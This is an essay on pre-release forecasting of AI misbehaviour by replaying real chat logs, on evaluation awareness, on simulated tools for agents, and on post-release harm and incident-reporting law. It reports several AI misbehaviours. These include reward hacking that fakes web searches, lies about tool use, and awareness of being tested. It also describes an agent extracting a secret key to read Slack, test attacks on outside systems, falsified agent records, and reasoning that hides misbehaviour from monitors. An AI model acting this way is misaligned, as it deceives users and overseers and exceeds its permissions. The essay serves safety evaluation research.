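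OpenAI's usual tests for prohibited content also use real conversations, but OpenAI chooses ones that earlier models handled badly. It warns that error rates on these difficult prompts do not represent average traffic. A random sample of conversations is representative, and testers can use it to check for different failures without designing a separate set of prompts for each.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, across four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of prohibited content, such as harassment or reinforcing someone's delusions. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

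### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate OpenAI later observed, but the worst were off by far more.

When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted whether it rose or fell in 92% of cases (12 of 13), compared with 54% (7 of 13) for the difficult prompts. This is the most quoted result, and The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* also reports it. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where the prompts drew no bad answers from any of the models and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the replays would score 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts 7 out of 10.

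A developer also can't know before release which rates will move that much, because it has only the replays' forecasts. By the rounded figures in the paper's appendix, the replays forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of 27 comparisons. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of those 12, but by a factor of at least 1.5 in only seven. A warning from a replay therefore deserves attention, but a developer should expect some of the predicted changes to turn out small.

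The replays did no better overall than a much simpler forecast, which is that each rate will stay where it was for the previous model. Williams and colleagues compared the two by how surprising each forecast made the later count. If graders flag K of N real replies and the forecast was p, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. For GPT-5.4, the replays scored better than the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, which is no sign of an advantage). They won in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates moved by at least 1.5 times and in only 3 of the other 9.

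The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
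| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method worked best in the first row. Lies about tools more than tripled, and OpenAI could have known this without exposing anyone to the new model. The largest error is in the last row, where the forecast was 21 times too low. A developer who believed that forecast would have expected calculator hacking to almost disappear, but it tripled.

The average score depends heavily on a few such rows. In the registered analysis, someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting that number turned a small average advantage for the replays into a small disadvantage, though neither was statistically significant.

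Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates, on a logarithmic scale, across three releases. This is less impressive than it sounds, because behaviours that are common in one model tend to be common in the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the rates in the appendix give a correlation of about 0.88 for forecasts from the replays and 0.87 for forecasts that assume no change from the previous model.

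OpenAI registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release, and they were not significantly more accurate than the difficult prompts or an assumption of no change. It then made the replays more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already public. The team did not look at the real rates until the next day, so the new forecasts were still blind. They beat the difficult prompts, but the margin shrank after the researchers corrected a mistake that had made the prompts look worse. The researchers do not treat the final result as confirmation.

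To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own public conversations. A perfect replay would have produced the same rates as the real product. The rates differed for the worst forecasts, so most of the error in those forecasts came from the replay software rather than the age of the conversations. With perfect software, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that they generated replies through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT's users, and say they have since fixed this. Only forecasts for later models can show how much the fix helped.

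OpenAI already uses this method for releases. Before launching GPT-5.5, OpenAI had it answer messages from recent GPT-5.4 conversations. From the results, thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, judged the two models roughly even, with GPT-5.5 giving more overconfident answers and pretending to be human more often, but inventing fewer tool results.

### What finding calculator hacking proves

OpenAI used the term "calculator hacking" for a behavior that appeared with GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developer wanted. A user might trust the answer more because they believe the model looked something up.

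Williams and colleagues report that their automated audit would have found this habit before GPT-5.1's release. The habit did not need to appear in the older model's conversations, because the new model produced it when answering the same messages. An important advantage of replay is that it can reveal a failure no user has yet met.

But OpenAI ran the audit after it knew about calculator hacking, which was not hard to find because it was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study in GPT-5.1. Catching one common failure gives little idea of how many rarer ones the audit would catch. Williams and colleagues call the evidence limited for similar reasons.

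The researchers know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT over this period, so the audit found every known case, but there was only one. Known cases came partly from similar searches of real conversations, and a failure that both searches missed would not be among them. For GPT-5.4, the researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misalignment. They concluded that none occurred more often than about 3 times in 100,000, assuming the search never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times.

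### Whether a model can tell a replay from real use

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. A replay should be harder for a model to recognise as a test, because the messages come from real users.

Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. OpenAI reports a figure of 5.1% for replayed conversations. GPT-5.2 seemed to rely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved students with homework and people trying the model out.

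A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for metagaming, meaning thoughts about how someone will grade or monitor its work. They found it in 62% to 76% of transcripts from alignment tests and in 0.12% of real conversations. The replays were close to real use on this measure too.

These results are strong, but GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations, so the earlier replies in each one were in its own style. In an actual forecast, the earlier replies come from an older model, and the new model might detect the difference.

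Later figures suggest that replays still sometimes trigger evaluation awareness, at least in agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the company replayed its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases. The rate was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original work. The 0.76% figure is not directly comparable because several models did the original work, but Astra and Sol were given identical replays, and Astra's rate was more than three times Sol's.

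### Simulating tools for agents

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files, servers and websites which have changed since the original task. An untested model with access to the live systems could cause the damage that the developer is trying to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have a second AI model play the part of the tools. When the agent asks to read a file or run a command, the second model writes what the computer would plausibly have returned. Williams and colleagues gave it four aids:

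- the original conversation, so that a repeated call gets the same result as before;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can run commands;
- a database of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

The researchers tested the simulator on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. Another model acted as judge, comparing the real ending of a task with a simulated one and choosing which was real. Without the aids, the judge mistook the simulation for the real ending 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had been guessing. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator against this kind of judge, so a new judge might do better.

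In another, more useful check, GPT-5.4 replayed tasks it had originally done. OpenAI says the rates of misaligned behaviour in the replays were just about within the margin of error of the original rates.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks and counted serious violations, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The replay had to be large because a thousand tasks would probably have contained no such case.

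The fall from 73 to 34 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the way it was measured may explain part of it. The monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does. This matters more for deception than for visible actions such as deleting data. Astra's greater suspicion of tests may also explain the fall, although the gap remained when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had expressed that suspicion.

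AISI's tests of Astra show why a model's suspicion that it is in a simulation is hard to interpret. AISI also used AI models to imitate tools, but in invented hacking challenges instead of replayed work. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified specific errors in the simulation. The attacks would be less worrying if Astra attacked only what it correctly believed to be simulated. But in some earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described real systems as simulated before exceeding their limits.

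### What outsiders can do with WildChat

Outsiders lack a developer's recent conversations, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Participants got free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote.

Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5-series models write the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a modest success for conversations two or three years old, but it isn't accurate enough to settle a close decision about a release.

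Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that even these old conversations brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to real use. A careful outside group with early access to GPT-5.1 might therefore have found this behavior without any of OpenAI's private data.

Replaying WildChat conversations gives much less accurate results for agents. In the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link most closely to agents' work, such as misrepresenting completed tasks, they found errors about 37 times larger than in the others. The sampled conversations have little in common with hours of automated programming. About two-thirds contain no more than two messages from the user, and 3% contain only a greeting.

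Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning. Without access to that reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour in Sheahan and Carroll's analysis rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for one category, concealing uncertainty, roughly tripled. That makes sense, since a confident answer looks the same whether or not the reasoning expressed doubt.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Their ranking closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. An OpenAI model judged the answers, which may have biased the results in OpenAI's favour. The results changed little with a different judge, but that judge was also made by OpenAI.

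All these measures of accuracy come from OpenAI's tests of its own models. WildChat's participants were using ChatGPT's models, so the data may work better for OpenAI's models than for its rivals'. Williams and colleagues ask other developers to check public data against their own private records. Anthropic has already used old requests to measure Fable 5.1's false alarms, but Anthropic or Google could test the method more strongly by publishing forecasts before a release and the actual rates a month later.

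Public conversations solve only half of an outsider's problem. To forecast anything before release, an evaluator also needs the unreleased model.

### What old conversations leave out

OpenAI says its replays can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations where failures are likely, then correcting for the oversampling, much as Angell and colleagues did with individual replies. This helps only if the developer can guess which conversations are likely to produce failures. OpenAI therefore describes replays as a complement to red teams, not a replacement.

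A replay also stops after one reply. If a new model flatters people a little more each day, the replay won't show the effect on them, because the older model wrote all the earlier replies. The forecast for emotional reliance was three times too low. Differences in the replay software may explain that error, so it is not clear evidence of this weakness, but it is still concerning because emotional reliance is the category closest to slow harm. In early trials, simulating several exchanges did not noticeably improve the forecasts, and a simulated user may not grow attached to a chatbot the way a real one does.

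People also change what they ask when a model can do more. OpenAI paused internal use of a model that works for long periods after incidents inside the company, and wrote that a test should match both the kind and the length of the tasks the model will really do. Old records contain few tasks that were too long for older models, such as running a business overnight. Williams and colleagues accept that their results across the GPT-5 series do not show how well the method would work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

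Attackers adapt too. Replaying last month's jailbreaks shows whether the old methods still work, but not which new ones people will find.

Like other usage data, the sample leaves out groups such as business customers and people who had not let OpenAI use their conversations. The ChatGPT study also excluded temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so it would not have included a conversation in which a patient uploaded a blood test.

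### Why the method still needs a public

OpenAI could test GPT-5.4 by replaying past conversations only because many people had already used GPT-5.2 and encountered its failures. The replay lets OpenAI see how the new model handles the same requests without exposing people a second time. It makes sense to run it before an A/B test, which gives the new model to real users.

A company that serves only approved partners can replay only those partners' conversations. If these are mostly about software flaws, the forecast will be good for security work but nearly useless for conversations about medical questions or loneliness. A company with a completely new kind of product has no past conversations to replay.

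A developer that stopped releasing models broadly could still rely on its old records for a while. WildChat gives a rough idea of how long, although its participants differ from ChatGPT's users in more than when their conversations took place. Conversations two or three years old still produced usable forecasts for ordinary chat, but poor ones for agents.

WildChat also suggests a way to find failures with less public exposure. Its participants agreed beforehand to share their conversations and used models whose faults were fairly well known. A developer could pay a representative panel to use an older model for everyday purposes, then replay the panel's conversations with each new model. At 50 conversations each, 20,000 people would supply a million. But the developer would have to collect new conversations every few months as habits changed, and fraudsters and people in crisis would seldom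 join the panel.

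## Which failures the public may be left to find

A developer that makes good use of testers, previews and replays will still release models with faults it has not found. Leaving the public to find a fault is easier to justify in some cases than in others, and six questions help to tell them apart:

1. How bad is a single case?
2. Can anyone undo the harm?
3. Who suffers it, and did they agree to the risk?
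4. How quickly will somebody notice?
5. How quickly can the developer fix the fault wherever the model runs?
6. Could testers with limited access have found it at a reasonable cost?

Regardless of other considerations, a developer should not leave the public to find a fault that could cause a catastrophe, or irreversible harm to people who never agreed to the risk. A mild harm that only the user suffers is tolerable if somebody will notice it soon. Most faults fall between these two, and for them the cost of a test matters a great deal, because a developer that skips a cheap test is saving money by putting its customers at risk.

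A developer can't ask these questions about a fault nobody has imagined, but can still consider the worst outcome that the system's abilities and access would allow. A chatbot that suggests recipes might poison someone, but it can't delete a hospital's records the way an agent with an administrator's password can. Developers should therefore rely less on the public to find failures in systems that have more access.

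### Harm before a fix

For faults that cause many small harms, a developer can estimate the total with a simple product:

conversations per day × failure rate × harm per failure × days until fixed

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and gives a dangerously wrong drug dose in one in a million of them, or 100 a day. One in 20 people who get this advice follows it and is ill for two days, so the average harm per failure is 0.1 sick days. The developer takes ten days to notice the fault and five more to fix it. With these invented numbers, the fault causes 100 × 0.1 × 15, or 150, sick days.

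The fault takes longer to find in a smaller release, so starting with 1% of the traffic doesn't cut this total by 99%. If one failure in 100 leads to a useful report, and staff need ten reports to see the pattern, they will notice it after about 1,000 failures, however many people use the product. The table also includes a fault that is a thousand times more common.

| Failure rate | Share of traffic | Days to notice | Failures before staff notice | Failures during the repair | Sick days |
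|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 0.01 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 50,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 600 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100% | 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 150 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 | About 100 |

A small release prevents nearly all the harm from the common fault but only a third of the harm from the rare one, and staff need almost three years to notice it. Better reporting would help more. If one failure in ten led to a report, the full release would cause about 60 sick days.

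The formula stops being useful when a single failure is a catastrophe. Suppose each failure would kill 10,000 people. At a rate of one in a billion conversations, the formula gives 1,000 deaths a day, and at one in a trillion it gives one. Both figures are averages, and on any actual day either nobody dies or thousands do. The number of days until a fix also matters little, because fixing the model can't undo the deaths. By the rule of three, the developer would need three trillion conversations without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a trillion, which would take this service about 82 years.

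The formula also fails when the developer can't repair every copy of the model. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can offer a corrected version but can't recall the copies people already have. Someone who uses the faulty version to write fraud scripts has no reason to update it. A fault that is tolerable in a hosted chatbot may therefore be intolerable in a model anyone can download.

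### Five failures

A flattering tone is the failure best left for the public to find, because one compliment does little damage, the person who receives it chose to use the product, and OpenAI was able to withdraw its most flattering version of GPT-4o within days. But flattery can be dangerous when someone has stopped taking medication, and users may not notice a gradual change. Developers can reasonably leave the public to find a new and irritating mannerism, but not a kind of flattery that an existing test would catch. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a New York law signed in October 2026 restricts manipulative or sycophantic responses to minors from June 2027.

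No developer can remove every wrong answer before release, so the subject and frequency of the remaining errors matter most. A wrong date for a battle does little harm, so the public can be left to find it. A wrong dose is more dangerous because users rarely recognise it, and it may harm a patient whose nurse asked the question. Pharmacists could check answers about the few hundred most common medicines before release, but they could not check every combination, so some rare errors would remain for the public to find.

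Most of the questions weigh against leaving encouragement of self-harm for the public to find. Death is irreversible, a person in crisis is poorly placed to weigh the risk, and a single tester found disturbing answers as early as 2020. But a developer can't keep suicidal people away from a product with a billion users, and withdrawing it would also remove whatever help it gives them. It is fair to expect the developer to test long conversations first and then keep looking for failures, without waiting for a bereaved family to report one. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to take reasonable steps to detect and address suicidal thoughts, according to Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety*. The law defines a companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human relationship, so a general assistant may not be covered.

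Help with weapons fails every question, because the victims never agreed to the risk, the attacker hides, any fix comes too late for the people already hurt, and specialists can test for it with limited access. The exception is a jailbreak that produces only what an attacker could easily get elsewhere, but people disagree about whether "elsewhere" includes other AI models. Anthropic's draft severity scale includes them. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes published information only if a similar version is available from a source other than a foundation model (the general-purpose AI behind chatbots), so a developer couldn't rely on that exclusion by pointing to a rival's chatbot.

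When an agent enters other people's systems, outsiders bear the harm. Even if they can rebuild a server, they can't get back copied data. After the Hugging Face break-in, no developer can count on its own monitoring to end such an incident quickly. Staff and chosen testers can look for this behaviour with simulated tools, without putting anyone at risk. The public could still reasonably be left to find small oversteps, such as an agent editing the wrong file, if the agent starts with few permissions and the user can undo what it does.

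### What medicine learns after approval

Medicine also finds harms in two stages, first in limited trials and then by monitoring everyone who takes the drug. Most of the main trials behind US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge. If a side effect never appears among 1,000 patients, the rule of three implies that it probably affects fewer than 3 in 1,000, but it could still harm almost 3,000 of the drug's first million users.

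Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues measured how often important safety problems emerged after approval. Their 2017 study, summarised in Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017), covered all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They followed the medicines until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years, and counted 123 safety events: 3 withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label) and 59 FDA safety communications. These affected 32% of the medicines, and the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

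Supporters of broad release and supporters of chosen testers can both cite these figures. The trials had missed something serious about nearly a third of the medicines, yet only three of the 222 were dangerous enough to withdraw. The true number of problems is probably higher, because the count includes only harms that somebody noticed and the FDA acted on.

It is less clear how much a longer review would help. The median drug review took 311 days, according to Janet Fricker of ecancer, whereas the voluntary American scheme for AI allows officials up to 30 days. Pharmacy Times reports that safety events were more frequent among drugs the FDA approved through an accelerated pathway or close to its deadline. But safety events were less frequent among drugs it reviewed in under 200 days, perhaps because the simplest applications are the quickest to assess.

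The comparison with AI fails in several ways. People in a drug trial sign a consent form after someone has explained the known risks. After approval, patients usually get the drug from a doctor who knows what else they take and can stop the treatment, while chatbot users have no one like that. Drug companies must also report serious side effects and often have to keep studying the drug. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that 97 of the 110 new medicines the FDA approved from 2009 to 2012 came with at least one required follow-up study. AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to study how a released model affects its users.

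Studies required after a drug goes on sale don't always reveal much. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* examined 24 of them. Of the 22 that measured effectiveness, none had results significantly different from those of the earlier trials. This mildly supports the view that a good limited test can predict what happens later, although a drug has a much narrower range of uses than a chatbot.

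A drug also stays the same for decades, whereas OpenAI released four successive GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. If a harm took 4.2 years to surface, the model that caused it would already have been replaced, and investigators might never establish which version was responsible. But a developer can replace a hosted model for everyone in a day, while a withdrawn medicine may sit in people's cupboards for years.

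### Experiments on the public

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, regards introducing any technology with little operating experience as a social experiment. He starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. People don't know a technology's effects while it is still easy to change, and by the time they do, it may be too entrenched to change. Van de Poel proposes introducing a technology gradually, monitoring it and adapting. He derives sixteen conditions for doing so responsibly from codes for medical research, including the Nuremberg Code.

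| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits; monitoring that respects privacy; ability and willingness to adapt or stop; containment of risks as far as reasonably possible; deliberate scaling up; flexibility, without lock-in; no damage to society's resilience |
| Doing good | A reasonable expectation of social benefit; clear responsibilities |
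| Respecting autonomy | Informed subjects; approval by democratically legitimate bodies; subjects' influence over the experiment; a way for them to withdraw |
| Justice | Protection, exclusion or special benefit for vulnerable people; fair distribution of hazards and benefits; reversible harm, or compensation |

He doesn't require each person's consent. It can be impossible to identify everyone a technology will affect, and requiring them all to agree would give any one of them a veto, however large the benefits to others. People also can't give informed consent to risks nobody knows about. That includes chatbot users who click to accept the terms, since the developer can't warn them of a fault it hasn't found.

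Staged releases, monitoring and rollbacks partly meet the conditions about harm. Broad release does much worse on autonomy. No democratic body approves individual models, participants in A/B tests usually don't know they are in one, and Hugging Face could not withdraw because it had never agreed to take part in an experiment. The conditions also require that there be no other reasonable way to learn, which is a strong reason to use chosen testers and replays first.

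Van de Poel acknowledges some of the difficulties. He says the conditions are not a checklist, may need revision and can give way to stronger moral reasons. But he doesn't rank the conditions, so a company could claim that the benefits of its product outweigh almost any condition it has failed to meet. Democratic approval could also let a majority impose risks on a minority, so he adds the rights to influence the experiment and withdraw from it. The scheme also depends on somebody being able to stop the experiment, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anyone could stop a misaligned superintelligence.

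Others will object that the conditions are too strict. Developers can always run one more test, so requiring them to exhaust every other way of learning could delay a useful product indefinitely. A commentary on van de Poel's article in the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) raises the question of why nobody insisted on trials before the iPhone went on sale, when a revolutionary cancer drug would have needed a decade of them. Cleveland State University's *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* argues that controls should be as strict as in medicine, because technology can affect people at least as much. But a decade without smartphones would also have disadvantaged people who had not consented to it.

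People who can't use a model lose whatever it would have done for them. In the earlier example, suppose the new chatbot's better advice would prevent 1,000 more sick days each day than the old one's. A 30-day delay for more tests would then result in 30,000 extra sick days and prevent at most 150. This result depends on the invented gain, and a company has an obvious reason to overestimate the real one. The gain should also be measured against the model people already have, so it may be close to zero for a minor update. Still, a regulator that counted only the harms of release would approve almost nothing.

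Many cancer patients with few other options would rather have a drug early, and it can be reasonable for them to accept more risk. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of the 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020 later had a safety action, though the FDA withdrew only two for safety reasons. (This count includes lesser warnings that Downing and colleagues left out, so its 69% isn't comparable with their 32%.) Patients who choose early access mostly endanger themselves, but someone who wants early access to an agent that might break into other people's computers can't consent on those people's behalf.

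Limited access also raises a fairness problem. Approved partners are often large companies, which get a model's benefits first while people with no doctor or lawyer wait. Limited access would be easier to defend if developers chose some early users for their need as well as their expertise.

### Where companies and laws draw the line

California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), each framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it applies safeguards, and how it reviews the thresholds and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The law concerns only catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a model could contribute, in one incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over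 $1 billion in damage.

Within those limits, companies choose their own thresholds, and crossing one does not necessarily prevent a release, as the launch of GPT-6 Astra showed. A developer can set whatever standard it likes for flattery or wrong doses. OpenAI's promise to block launches over behaviour problems is company policy, which this law does not require.

Incident-reporting laws follow a similar line. California and New York both require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which they define in the same four ways:

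- access to a model's weights without permission, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's deception of its developer to get round controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

The table compares the two laws, using Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* and the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

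| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for a report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred, or has reasonable grounds to believe so |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
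| Anonymised annual report to lawmakers | From 2027 | From 2028 |

In New York, the 24-hour warning does not replace the 72-hour report, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

Most of the failures that broad release reveals would not count under either law. Neither an update that makes a chatbot flatter users nor a series of wrong doses would normally qualify. One person's suicide after a chatbot encouraged it would normally qualify only if a court took a very broad view of "loss of control". Even the Hugging Face break-in fits only the category about deception, and only if the agents' attempts to falsify their records meet its conditions. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion as high, and says it is unclear what will happen after a company files a report.

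The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold for reporting. It requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and harm to one person's health can count as a serious incident.

Outsiders will learn little from the American reports. Both states exempt them from public-records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the copies California's lawmakers receive may omit what companies call trade secrets. Members of the public can also submit reports, in California through a portal that Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes. But both laws require officials to review developers' reports and only permit them to review those from the public.
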